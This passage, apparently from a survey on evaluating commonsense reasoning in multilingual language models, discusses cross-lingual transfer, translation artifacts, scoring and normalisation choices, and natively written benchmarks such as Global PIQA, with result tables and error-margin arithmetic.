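There is some evidence that the skill transfers across languages better than the knowledge. Sakai and colleagues built separate sets of questions for eight languages and found that models transferred well between them on questions that language models could easily solve, but less well on questions that needed deeper knowledge. This is only suggestive, because harder questions make every kind of failure more likely.

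*It's All in the Heads* examines attention heads, the components that let a model draw on other tokens when it processes a given one. In languages without training examples, a simple classifier that used only the heads' outputs did better than tuning the whole model. Only a small group of heads was useful, and they were largely the same across languages. This could explain how the ability to resolve pronouns transfers to a new language, but it doesn't explain the model's knowledge that a big trophy won't fit in a small suitcase.

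### Extra training on mixed-language sentences

Lin and colleagues thought XLM-R's weakness was that it had only ever practised on single tokens and never on judging whole sentences. They added a round of training before the English tuning, which they call multilingual contrastive pretraining. It reuses the sentences of the Mickey Probe:

1. Pick a language at random and take the true sentence of an item in that language.
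2. Pick several other languages and take one false sentence from each.
3. Train the model to give the true sentence the highest score.

A true sentence in German might thus compete with false ones in Hindi, Russian and Spanish.

After this training, XLM-R Large's average rose from 53.8% to 56.5% on X-CSQA and from 56.0% to 58.3% on X-CODAH. None of the extra sentences were in Arabic, Japanese, Polish, Portuguese, Swahili or Urdu, yet the model improved in all six languages on both tests. On X-CSQA, the gains in these languages ranged from 0.2 points in Japanese to 3.9 in Arabic and averaged about 2, compared with about 3 in the other ten. A change of a point or two in a single language could be due to chance, but chance probably doesn't explain the overall pattern.

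Something the model learned in other languages therefore helped it with Urdu, although it is unclear what. The Mickey sentences state everyday facts, and some may come up in X-CSQA. The training also gives the model practice at picking one statement out of several, which is very close to the test task. Lin and colleagues found that after this training the model needed fewer tuning steps to do well, as one would expect if it had already practised.

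The method did not make more of the models' English common sense available in other languages, at least as measured by the gap between those languages and English. English rose by 2.8 points, about as much as the average, so its lead over the mean of the other 15 languages barely changed, from 13.7 points before the extra training to 13.9 after it. The smaller XLM-R gained less, and its Swahili score on X-CSQA fell from 29.6% to 28.1%.

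### Prompting instead of tuning

Researchers can test current models without tuning them. They give the model the question, perhaps after a few worked examples, and either read the answer it writes or compare the probabilities it assigns to the options. *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Language Models* is an early example. Its 7.5-billion-parameter model, XGLM, beat a GPT-3 model of similar size by a wide margin on average across languages, especially in those with less text.

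Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so it avoids the advantage English could gain from training on thousands of English questions. But the model still has to work out the task from the prompt, and it can fail at this in one language but not another. In *mSCoRe*, Ngo, Dernoncourt and Nguyen (2025) used a prompt that requires the model to reason in labelled steps before answering. On their easiest questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.0% in German, 23.0% in English and 17.5% in Japanese. The English and Japanese scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

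Llama's knowledge of everyday life is surely no better in German than in English. A version further trained on reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.5% in both languages and 61.5% in Japanese. The original model presumably had the knowledge but had trouble with the instructions.

### Recent results

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MuBench*, made the broadest recent comparison. They had GPT-4o translate 12 English test sets into 60 other languages, translate the results back, and grade how well the meaning had survived. If an item failed their checks in one language, they removed it from all of them. Three of the sets test common sense:

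- StoryCloze, the English original of XStoryCloze, with 1,332 items per language after filtering.
- WinoGrande, a large collection of problems modelled on Winograd schemas, with 1,260.
- HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible of four continuations, with 9,088.

The table gives accuracy in English, followed by the average across languages:

| Model | StoryCloze | WinoGrande | HellaSwag |
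|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3% / 97.7% | 82.0% / 71.7% | 93.8% / 83.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.5% / 79.1% | 76.8% / 63.5% | 80.4% / 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 87.3% / 71.9% | 78.0% / 59.2% | 83.8% / 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% / 61.9% | 66.4% / 51.7% | 76.4% / 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 71.4% / 54.3% | 53.8% / 50.4% | 50.0% / 29.4% |

GPT-4o's scores aren't directly comparable with the other models' scores, because GPT-4o wrote out its answers, while Han and colleagues scored the other models by the probability of each option. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage because it translated the questions it was answering.

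GPT-4o's gap is 1.6 points on StoryCloze and more than 10 on the other two sets, with the same languages and the same translator. StoryCloze is so easy for GPT-4o that there is little room for a gap. The Qwen2.5 models show a similar effect when a test is too hard. On HellaSwag, their gap grows from 20.5 points in the smallest model to 36.9 in the 7B model, then shrinks to 28.8 in the largest. The smallest model scores close to the 25% chance level in most languages and not very well in English either. As the models get bigger, English improves first and the other languages follow. The gap can therefore grow while scores improve in every language, and a small gap may only mean that the test is too hard or too easy for the model.

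The per-language scores in *MuBench* are averages over all 12 sets, most of which have little to do with common sense. Gemma 3 27B scores 59% in English, 57% in German, 51% in Hindi, 50% in Swahili and 46% in Burmese. GPT-4o scores 78% in English, 67% in Swahili and 58% in Burmese, but only 65% in German. It may have lost points in German for answering in an unexpected form, since Han and colleagues required its answers to match the expected text exactly. Bad translations are an unlikely cause, because Gemma scored only two points lower in German than in English on the same questions.

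The scores in *mSCoRe* are more even. On the easiest questions, GPT-4o got 80.5% in English and Chinese, 82.0% in Japanese, 78.0% in French and 75.0% in German. These languages all have plenty of training text. Ngo and colleagues took the questions from mCSQA, which has a separately built set for each language, so the German questions may be harder. With only 200 questions per language, each score also has a margin of error of five or six points.

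Comparing two models in the same language avoids the first problem. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model based on GPT-4o, scored within about 2.5 points of GPT-4o in four of the languages, but its 64.5% in Chinese was 16 points below GPT-4o's score. Ngo and colleagues suggest that specialised training on mathematics and code may have weakened o1's common sense, but that wouldn't explain why its score was so much lower in Chinese and hardly any lower in Japanese.

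MULTICOM, the sentence-writing test by Martínez-Murillo and colleagues, reverses the usual direction of translation. Its 969 test items per language originated in Spanish and were machine-translated into English and Valencian. The Dutch version was translated from the English. Models still did best in English, which suggests that English being the original language is not the only reason they do best on other tests in English.

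How far English leads depends on the scoring. The researchers compared each sentence a model wrote with a sensible sentence and with an absurd one containing the same words. For "learn", "piano" and "dad", the sensible one has a father encouraging his child to learn the piano, and the absurd one involves dancing on the moon in plastic shoes. The more a model's sentence resembles the sensible one rather than the absurd one, the better. These are the differences in similarity for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on two of the measures:

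| Language | Similarity of meaning | Similarity of grammatical links |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.194 | 0.193 |
| Valencian | 0.093 | 0.139 |
| Dutch | 0.040 | 0.185 |
| Spanish | 0.031 | 0.103 |

Dutch reaches a fifth of the English figure on one measure and nearly matches English on the other. Spanish comes last on both, yet human raters put it second, after English. They rated only 20 sentences per language, and Catalan speakers rated the Valencian ones. This model seems clearly strongest in English, but the order of Dutch, Spanish and Valencian is unsettled.

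The models tested in MULTICOM have at most nine billion parameters, and the newest ones in *MuBench* are GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Stronger models have probably narrowed these gaps, as the *Global PIQA* results from early 2026 suggest.

### Giving the same model the question in English

When a model does worse in Swahili, it may lack the relevant fact, or it may know the fact but be unable to use it when the question is in Swahili. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by translating the Swahili questions into English and giving them to the same model. When Ponti and colleagues did this with Google Translate, XLM-R Large's accuracy on the Swahili questions rose 13.8 points to 74.0%. The model must already have had the knowledge behind most of those extra correct answers. On the Mandarin questions, where it had scored 78.6% without translation, translating them made almost no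 difference.

*Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2023) reports the same comparison for an untuned XGLM model with 1.7 billion parameters. On XStoryCloze, the model scored 64.3% in English and averaged 56.5% in the other ten languages. When a separate system translated the questions into English, the average rose to 60.7%, closing slightly more than half of the gap. When XGLM translated them itself, the average was 55.9%, no better than when it answered directly. At that size, the model was probably too weak in the other languages to apply its commonsense knowledge.

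Ponti and colleagues also tested whether a word list could help XLM-R with two languages missing from its pretraining corpus, Quechua and Haitian Creole. After tuning on Social IQa, the smaller XLM-R scored 51.0% in Quechua. Further training on 5,000 pairs of English and Quechua words raised its score to 57.4%. The same method raised its score in Haitian Creole from 49.2% to 55.4%. A word list contains no information about how people react to everyday events, so any common sense behind the gains must have come from other languages. But 57.4% is no higher than XLM-R Large scored in several languages when it was given the answer options without the situation. The smaller model may have learned just enough Quechua to tell which option sounds more likely.

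Translating the questions shows that a model has knowledge it fails to use, but not why it fails. The cause could even be odd wording in the original Swahili that Google Translate happened to fix.

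## Checks on translation and scoring

A poorly worded translation, or a scoring rule that favors some languages, can make a model score lower in one language than in another even when it knows just as much in both. To measure this effect, researchers keep the model the same, change the translation or the scoring rule, and check how much the difference in scores changes.

### Translated text is harder in any language

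The concern that translation itself can change test results goes back to *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020). The paper examined XNLI, a test in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. Professional translators had put the English pairs into 14 languages, but they translated the two sentences separately, so a word that appears in both, such as "doctor", may be translated in two different ways. Models tend to treat shared words as a sign that the second sentence follows from the first, so in translation they miss more of the pairs where it does. XLM-R Large, tuned on ordinary English pairs, chose "follows" 32.4% of the time in English but 27.0% in the other languages, although the true share is a third in all of them.

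Artetxe and colleagues then reversed the direction of translation. Spanish speakers wrote a new test in Spanish, and professionals translated it into English. XLM-R scored 81.0% in Spanish and 77.5% in English, although it had been fine-tuned on English. The apparent gap between the languages had reversed, presumably because the English version was now the translation.

Fine-tuning XLM-R on translated text narrowed its XNLI gap between English and the other 14 languages from 10.0 points to 7.3. The training pairs were machine-translated into Finnish, which isn't one of the test languages. Average accuracy in the 14 languages rose from 80.4% to 82.9%, while accuracy in English hardly changed.

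Researchers created the same mismatch when they tuned XLM-R on original English commonsense questions and tested it on translations. The effect could be smaller in this case. Artetxe and colleagues found weaker and less consistent effects on question-answering tests, where translators saw each question together with the text containing the answer.

### How one item can break

WinoGrande has an item in which someone prefers their own necklace to a friend's bracelet "because the ___ is cheap". The options are "necklace" and "bracelet". The answer is "bracelet", since "cheap" here means tacky. Translation can spoil this item, or a close variant of it, in several ways:

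- **The distractor becomes true.** The usual Estonian word for "cheap", *odav*, mainly means low in price. Someone might well prefer the necklace because it cost less, so both answers are now defensible.
- **Grammar gives the answer away.** This is the problem with the trophy and the suitcase in French. With "it" in place of the blank, a correct German translation uses *es*, which fits the bracelet (*das Armband*) but not the necklace (*die Halskette*).
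- **The options merge.** Replace the jewellery with a watch and a clock. Spanish ordinarily calls both *reloj*, which leaves two identical options.

The German and Spanish versions are made up, but the Estonian problem comes from *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025), where Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues solved it by writing *maitsetu*, "tacky". They also found a machine-translated item in which the grammar reveals the answer. A girl eats fewer beans than meat because one of them made her full, and the translation uses a singular verb, so only "meat" fits.

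A translation error that makes an item ambiguous lowers scores, while one that gives away the answer raises them. These errors can cancel out, so a small score gap between languages doesn't prove that the translation is good.

Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. A back-translation filter like Lin and colleagues' could easily pass the *odav* sentence, because *odav* translates back into English as "cheap". *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a maths problem whose Chinese version said that all the apartments in each complex were vacant, instead of eight, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. The researchers used software to compare the numbers across nine translations of each item, but they found this error by reading the question.

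### A maths test before and after correction

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* provides the clearest before-and-after measurement. It re-examines MGSM, a set of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. GPT-5's scores on the original version looked odd, at 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and only 80.0% in French.

Some of the translations were wrong. One German question left out the word "not", so it asked how many girls were in the scouts instead of how many weren't. Another question said that an orange cost five times less than a watermelon, instead of "5 less". The scoring code also had errors. It deleted commas and treated every full stop as a decimal point, so it read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. It also didn't convert Bengali digits.

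The researchers replaced the code and corrected the questions, and they measured each change separately. These are some of the results, in per cent, with the gap to English in points:

| Model and language | Original | New scoring only | New questions only | Both | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 | 53.2 | 8.8 |
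| GPT-5 Nano, Telugu | 78.8 | 81.2 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

Scoring and translation problems contributed about equally to GPT-5's gap in French, and a gap of three questions remains. Gemma's problem in Bengali was mostly with digits. But GPT-OSS-20B does seem to be worse at these questions in Swahili.

The method partly produces the result for the strongest models. When most of the strong models failed a translated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro translated it again, and the researchers repeated this or reworded the question until models could solve it. This procedure might have replaced a well-translated Telugu question with an easier one if the models failed it because their Telugu was poor. The scoring fix doesn't have this problem, and it alone closed more than half of GPT-5's French gap. The strongest models also now get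 nearly everything right on MGSM, so a harder test could still reveal gaps between languages.

### Human and machine translations of a commonsense test

Maths problems have numerical answers and few cultural assumptions. WinoGrande is closer to the subject, and Ojastu and colleagues had its 1,767 test questions translated into Estonian by a translation student working with a professional translator. They compared this version with a translation by GPT-4o. The table gives average accuracy:

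| Models | English | Estonian, human translation | Estonian, machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five proprietary models | 88.2% | 87.8% | 81.4% |
| Four larger open models | 80.3% | 74.8% | 68.9% |
| Three small open models | 55.7% | 55.7% | 54.8% |

The proprietary models appear to be 6.8 points worse in Estonian with the machine translation, but the gap is only 0.4 points with the human translation. Each question has two options, so correcting for guessing would double both figures. The larger open models still have a gap of 5.5 points with the human translation. The small models score too close to chance (50%) for their results to show much. A second machine translation, by GPT-4.1 with long instructions about the known pitfalls, gave almost the same results as the first.

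The human translation had an advantage, however, because the translators repaired 89 questions that were ambiguous or wrongly marked in the English original and adapted 53 others to Estonian life. On the 89 faulty questions, the larger open models averaged 56.5% in English and 73.0% in the repaired Estonian. Repairing the English test as well would probably widen the proprietary models' gap between English and Estonian by a point or so. Without the repaired and adapted questions, the larger open models score 81.3% in English, 74.7% in the human translation and 70.7% in GPT-4.1's translation. Machine translation therefore accounts for 4.0 points of the 10.6-point gap between English and GPT-4.1's Estonian, and the other 6.6 points remain even with the human translation.

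Changed meanings explain less than half of the accuracy lost with machine translation. The student who had made the human translation judged that GPT-4o had altered the meaning of 246 questions, or 15.2% of those that were otherwise comparable. The larger open models scored 11.8 points lower on the machine versions of these questions than on the human versions. They scored 3.3 points lower on the questions whose meaning was preserved, but there are so many more of these questions that they account for about 60% of the total loss. Grammar is one likely cause. Estonian nouns have 14 cases, and the machine translation usually gave the options in their dictionary form, which often didn't fit the blank.

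Other languages show a similar pattern. In *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) had language models produce several translations of each question together with its options, then compare and correct them. Mid-sized models scored higher on these new translations than on existing ones, by an average of 3.42 points on WinoGrande across eight languages and 1.63 points on HellaSwag across four. In Bulgarian, an older WinoGrande translation made with professional translators gave even better results.

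Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated how much a translation error in a question lowers models' accuracy on it. They used DeepL translations of science, general knowledge and maths tests into EU languages, and had several language models mark the errors. In one French item, "wrong", meaning immoral, had become *faux*, meaning untrue. After allowing for whether a model could solve the English original, accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on questions with at least one translation error. GPT-5.2 marked errors in the translations used for 63% of the answers, which implies an overall loss of about 4.3 points. The estimate is a correlation, and GPT-5.2 agreed only moderately with professional translators about where the errors were. Removing the estimated effect hardly changed the models' ranking, so a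 poorly translated test may still show which model is best in a language while exaggerating how far all the models fall below their English scores.

Even a small share of bad translations can account for most of a strong model's remaining gap between English and another language. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents, estimates that at most about 6.4% of its dataset has translation defects. These defects accounted for 59% of the cases in which an agent succeeded at a task in English but never in the other language.

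### Scoring options by their probability

When researchers score each option by the total log-probability of its tokens, longer options are at a disadvantage, just as longer sentences are. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that the shortest option often gets the highest score.

The number of tokens a word takes depends on the language. A tokeniser's vocabulary comes from a sample of text, and frequent strings get their own tokens. If the sample was mostly English, common English words stay whole while Swahili words break into pieces. A script that was missing from the sample may be split into single bytes, so that each letter takes several tokens.

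The usual remedy is to divide the total by the option's length in tokens, characters or bytes. This can change which option wins. Take the question "What do people open when it rains?" in Swahili, with three options and invented probabilities:

| Option | Letters | Tokens | Total log-probability | Per token | Per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mwavuli* (umbrella) | 7 | 3 | −6.0 | −2.00 | −0.86 |
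| *kofia* (hat) | 5 | 2 | −5.0 | −2.50 | −1.00 |
| *miwani* (glasses) | 6 | 4 | −7.2 | −1.80 | −1.20 |

The option with the score closest to zero is taken as the model's answer. Using the total score selects "hat". Dividing the total by the number of tokens selects "glasses", because *miwani* is split into many tokens and the later tokens of a word are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. Only dividing by the number of letters selects the correct answer, "umbrella". With other numbers, dividing by letters could just as easily be the rule that selects a wrong answer.

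Each of these letters takes one byte, so dividing by bytes is the same as dividing by letters. In Hindi, each character takes three bytes, so dividing by bytes shrinks every option's score by the same factor and doesn't change the winner. The two rules can disagree when the options mix scripts, for example a Hindi word against a number in ordinary digits. *Beyond Metrics* (2024) notes that a widely used evaluation program divides by characters, although its documentation describes dividing by bytes, but this difference will seldom matter when comparing options within one question.

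*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* also describes another correction, which subtracts the log-probability that the option has without the question. This reduces the advantage of common words. In WinoGrande, the scored text can be the words after the blank, which are the same for both options. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for such evaluations, therefore applies no length correction there. Asking the model to answer with a letter such as "B" also avoids the problem, provided the model can follow the format.

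Length corrections do more harm when researchers compare scores across languages than when they compare options within a question. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) compares the scores of BLOOM, a multilingual model with published training data, on the same sentences in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. When scores were divided by the number of tokens, BLOOM appeared best at Russian, although it had seen little Russian in training, because the tokeniser splits Russian into many pieces that are easy to predict. When scores were divided by bytes or characters, BLOOM appeared worst at Chinese, the second most common of the four languages in its training data, because Chinese needs fewer characters and bytes for the same content. The difference in bytes is known as the byte premium. Only the total score for the whole sentence ranked the languages in line with the amount of training data.

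### Instructions, answers and reasoning in chat models

With chat models, researchers must choose a language for the instructions. In languages with plenty of text, the choice seems to make little difference. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) reports that English instructions did marginally worse than instructions in the language of the question, and that their results varied more between languages. In *BHRAM-IL* (2025), a hallucination benchmark for Indian languages, native-language prompts helped slightly in Hindi and Marathi and hurt slightly in Gujarati and Odia. The effect can be larger in low-resource languages. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that prompts in the language being tested substantially improved results on grammar questions, so a study that uses only English instructions may understate what a model can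 do.

Translating the question as well is a bigger change. It helped XLM-R in Swahili but lowered accuracy by 8.08 points, to 36.40%, in *CulturALL* (2026), whose questions depend on local culture.

Next, software has to find the answer in what the model wrote. The Bengali digits show that this can fail badly with numbers, but letters are easier. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), which covers 345,600 answers to multiple-choice questions, the share with no recognisable option ranged from 0.9% to 2.3% across question languages. In *Macaron* (2026), a multilingual reasoning test, the software marked a correct answer wrong in at most 1.27% of any model's responses. Such low rates depend on tolerant rules. *INCLUDE-2.0* first counted only letters inside a special tag, then added fallbacks for bare letters and phrases such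 as "the answer is B". GPT-4o's low German score in *MuBench* may be due to a lack of such rules.

Reasoning models complicate this further because they often think in English whatever the language of the question. According to *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025), they generally reason better in English but sometimes mistranslate the question. The model that struggled with *miale* in the Swahili physics problem is an example.

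Researchers can force a model to reason in the question's language, but this doesn't give a cleaner measurement. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) tried several methods on s1, a family of models that normally reasons in English. In languages with plenty of text, scores typically varied by no more than one or two points. The method that made the models comply almost every time had the worst accuracy. A forced model may also revert to its usual language, as *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) observed in Japanese.

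### The gaps that remain

Better tests shrink the gap most for strong models in languages with a fair amount of text. *Are Multilingual Models Improving?* (Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues, 2026) concludes that transfer is nearly solved on the corrected maths test and on a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in 29 languages. It uses "transfer" loosely, to mean how well accuracy in English carries over to other languages.

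Bajpai and colleagues also used questions based on Wikipedia articles that exist in only one language, and asked each question ten times in that language and in eleven others. GPT-OSS-120B's fitted success rate in the other languages was about 82% of its rate in the article's language. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B had almost the same ratio, although it knew fewer of the facts. People checked these translations, so machine-translation errors are unlikely to explain the gap. It is unclear whether everyday knowledge transfers the same way, since hardly any of it is confined to text in one language.

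Weaker models still trail in everyday reasoning and in maths, as the larger open models do in Estonian and GPT-OSS-20B does in Swahili. In low-resource languages, even the best models can trail on questions that involve hardly any translation. For an early version of *Global PIQA*, researchers wrote two-option questions directly in each language, and native speakers checked them. The best model for sub-Saharan African languages averaged 80.2%, compared with 95.6% for Western European languages, although the questions differed between languages.

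## Tests written by native speakers

Even a perfectly translated question can be more familiar in some places than in others. The XCOPA item about a bug in a girl's cereal assumes a breakfast that many speakers of Quechua or Swahili may not eat. Some common sense differs between communities, so a translated English test may partly measure what a model knows about life in English-speaking countries. A model that knows a lot about kitchens and weddings in Tanzania could get no credit for that knowledge.

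Lin and colleagues anticipated this objection when they made X-CSQA and X-CODAH. They removed questions about social behaviour that varies between cultures, such as weddings, but conceded that they had not measured the remaining bias. Removing these questions makes the comparison between languages fairer but leaves out a large part of everyday knowledge.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) measured the problem in a different kind of test, the original MMLU, which is a large English exam in school and university subjects. It found that 28% of the questions required culturally sensitive knowledge, and 84.9% of those requiring geographical knowledge were about North America or Europe. The ranking of models also changed when only the culturally sensitive questions were counted. An exam that includes law and history probably depends more on culture than questions about breaking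 glass do, so the 28% figure is not an estimate for commonsense tests. But researchers could label commonsense questions in the same way and score the culturally sensitive ones separately.

### Local questions in 116 language varieties

The alternative is to have people write questions in their own language. *Global PIQA* is the largest such test so far. For the first version, released in October 2025, 335 researchers from 65 countries contributed 100 questions in each of 116 language varieties. Each question gives a situation or the start of a sentence, and the model picks the better of two solutions or endings.

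The organisers wanted questions that an average native speaker could answer, with a wrong option similar to the right one and not absurd. They encouraged authors to use local foods, objects, customs and folklore. The questions include French ones about taking the Paris metro, Korean ones about military service, and Finnish ones about saunas and reindeer. One group read its questions aloud to parents and grandparents to check that they sounded like everyday speech.

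A revised version covers 136 varieties. Of the 146 groups that contributed to it, 128 drafted their questions without help from language models. Sixteen groups started from drafts by a model and had to discard many of them. The two groups that reported how much they kept had kept 14.6% and 22.0%.

About 60% of the questions in both versions are culturally specific. A question counts as culturally specific if it mentions a local holiday, tradition or saying, contains a word with no good English equivalent, or has an answer that probably varies by region. The share is high because the organisers chose these questions first when they cut each language's set to 100 questions. In the full collection behind the revised version, the share is 41%.

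The label overstates how much local knowledge the test requires. The researchers note that many of these questions mention a dish or tradition but can be answered without knowing it. The share also varies by language, from 100% in Hindi and Amharic to 16% in Swahili, 13% in English and 3% in Canadian French.

The test also contains some translated questions. One group wrote its Hungarian and Romanian questions in English first and had native speakers translate them. A Hindi author also wrote drafts in English, ran them through Google Translate and corrected the results.

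### The first results

These are average accuracies from the first version, in per cent:

| Model | Western Europe | Sub-Saharan Africa | All languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6 | 80.2 | 91.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.6 | 74.7 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5 | 94.7 | 70.4 | 88.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.1 | 67.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 88.7 | 61.5 | 80.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 85.0 | 41.8 | 75.4 |

The top three models, all closed, score within a point of each other in Western European languages but nearly ten points apart in African ones. After the correction for guessing, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.91 for Western Europe and 0.60 for sub-Saharan Africa, which widens the gap between the two regions from 15 points to 31.

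Some of the low scores probably reflect the test format. Gemma 2 27B scored 41.8% in African languages, well below chance, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The scoring software looks for a fixed closing phrase with the letter of the answer, and the model presumably often failed to produce it. GPT-5 also scored slightly lower in these languages than the smaller GPT-5 mini, which got 72.4%, and may have reached the length limit before finishing some answers. When the researchers tested GPT-5.4 for the revised version, about 1–3% of its responses exceeded that limit, mostly in languages with less text, and had to be rerun with less reasoning.

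People do better than the models on average. In informal checks, fifteen people answered questions in 12 language varieties without seeing the answer key. They averaged 95.1%, and nobody scored below 91%. The researchers warn that the groups who ran these checks may also have written better questions. To guard against this, they separately tested a native speaker on the Mandarin questions, after GPT-5 scored below 90% despite the large amount of text in that language. The speaker scored 95% in simplified characters and 93% in traditional ones.

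None of the 12 varieties is from sub-Saharan Africa, so there are no human scores for the languages where models do worst. We can't assume, for example, that every Ekpeye speaker would get 95% on the Ekpeye questions.

### What a hundred questions can show

With only 100 questions per language, luck matters. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* questions will usually fall within this margin of *p* (19 times out of 20):

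margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 80% accuracy on 100 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 points either way. For 95% accuracy, it is about 4 points. Each language has different questions, so the errors are independent, and the margin for the difference between two languages is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For languages at 95% and 80%, that is about 9 points.

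A gap of 15 points between two languages is therefore too large to be luck, but a gap between 95% and 90% could be luck, since the margin of error on that gap is about 7 points. Averages across languages are more reliable. Ten languages together have 1,000 questions, which reduces the margin at 80% accuracy to 2.5 points, so the difference between Western European and African languages is reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is also reliable. It is only 1.9 points, but it comes from 11,600 questions, and the margin for each model is about half a point.

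Rankings of individual languages are much less reliable. In the first version, no model reached 80% in seven varieties: Chakavian (74%), Idoma (71%), Lingala (68%), Burushaski (66%), Urhobo (64%), Manipuri (63%) and Ekpeye (60%). Each score has a margin of error of about 9 points, so most of this order could be due to chance. Ekpeye's score is above the guessing rate by only slightly more than that margin. With 116 varieties, about six scores will be off by more than the margin even if the test has no flaws.

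The margin also assumes that the questions are a fair sample of some larger set. It doesn't allow for one group of authors having written harder questions than another.

### The same questions beside the local ones

If local questions in Lingala are harder than those in French, the two scores aren't comparable, so the organisers planned a second, parallel part.

The researchers have now released the question set. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions on topics such as the properties of objects, what people can do with them, space, time and counting. They avoided local foods and customs, and took a few ideas from local questions that strong models had got wrong. The researchers then dropped the questions that didn't work in translation, leaving 103, each with four answer options.

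Two Gemini models made the first translations, and native speakers corrected them. The researchers had the question and each option translated separately, because a model given them together sometimes changed wrong options into right ones. Separate translation caused other problems, such as options whose grammatical gender didn't match the question, but the native speakers fixed most of these.

Comparing results on the two parts can help separate weak language ability from unfamiliar culture. A model that does well on the shared questions in English but badly on them in another language has trouble with that language. If it does well on the shared questions in that language but badly on the local ones, it can evidently read the language, so the problem must lie in its local knowledge or in the questions themselves.

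Here are the best scores that any model achieved on each part, with the scores corrected for guessing in brackets:

| Language | Shared questions | Local questions | Share of local questions that are culturally specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekpeye | 33% (0.11) | 70% (0.40) | 67% |
| Idoma | 37% (0.16) | 75% (0.50) | 83% |
| Isoko | 60% (0.47) | 96% (0.92) | 40% |
| Lingala | 92% (0.89) | 72% (0.44) | 53% |
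| Malagasy | 95% (0.93) | 76% (0.52) | 91% |
| Swahili | 98% (0.97) | 90% (0.80) | 16% |
| Hindi | 98% (0.97) | 97% (0.94) | 100% |
| English | 100% (1.00) | 96% (0.92) | 13% |

Weak language ability seems to explain the results in Ekpeye and Idoma, which are also spoken in Nigeria. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, got 100% of the shared questions right in English and 32% in Ekpeye. It clearly had the knowledge for nearly all the questions, so the 68-point gap must come from the language or the translation. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had gaps of 71 and 79 points between Ekpeye and their best languages.

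The pattern is reversed in Lingala and Malagasy. The best models evidently handle both languages well enough to answer everyday questions, but they miss about a quarter of the questions that local authors wrote.

Isoko, another Nigerian language, doesn't fit either explanation. A model that reads Isoko too poorly to get more than 60% on the shared questions should not get 96% on the local ones, and the 36-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. The local questions may be easier. They have two options instead of four, and a wrong option that sounds odd, or a few words borrowed from English, could give the answer away. Something similar may explain why models do better than chance on the local Ekpeye questions.

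These are the best scores for each part and may come from different models. A proper comparison would use the same model for both columns. Some of the languages with the lowest local scores, including Burushaski at 59%, also have no shared questions.

### Unfamiliar culture or hard questions

The best model missed 24 of the 100 Malagasy questions. Each question has two options, so a model that guessed on 48 questions and knew the rest would miss 24 on average. Since 91 of the questions are culturally specific, unfamiliar customs could easily account for all the errors.

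Missing cultural knowledge is a less plausible explanation for the errors in Lingala. The best model missed 28 questions, and only 53 are culturally specific. Guessing on all 53 would produce only 26 or 27 errors on average, so for cultural gaps to explain the score, the model would have to know almost nothing that helped with any of them. Yet the researchers say many such questions don't require local knowledge. Hard or faulty questions probably contributed.

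Cultural differences can explain little of the low score in Sundanese, a language of Indonesia. The best model scores 70% on 100 questions, only six of which are culturally specific, so at least 24 of its 30 errors are on other questions. In Javanese, a related language, 62 questions are culturally specific, yet the best score is 93%. The Sundanese test shares no questions with the tests in other languages, so the scores can't show whether the models read Sundanese badly or the questions are unusually hard.

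The labels are a weak point in this calculation. One of the lead researchers, a native English speaker, assigned most of them by reading machine translations into English, and repeated the work for 18 languages after the poor translations were corrected. Someone reading a question in English could easily miss that its answer depends on a local habit. The rules also exclude questions about ingredients such as rice or maize if the English words are common, even though people cook these ingredients differently in different places.

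Manipuri, a language of north-east India, appears in two scripts, and the best score on local questions is 91% in Bengali script and 64% in Meitei script. The gap could come from the rarer Meitei script, the questions, or both, since 17% of the Bengali-script questions and 100% of the Meitei-script questions are culturally specific. Writing Tamil, Telugu or Kannada in Latin letters instead of their own scripts changes the best scores by at most three points. But models are trained on plenty of text in Latin letters, so this doesn't settle whether Meitei script lowers scores.

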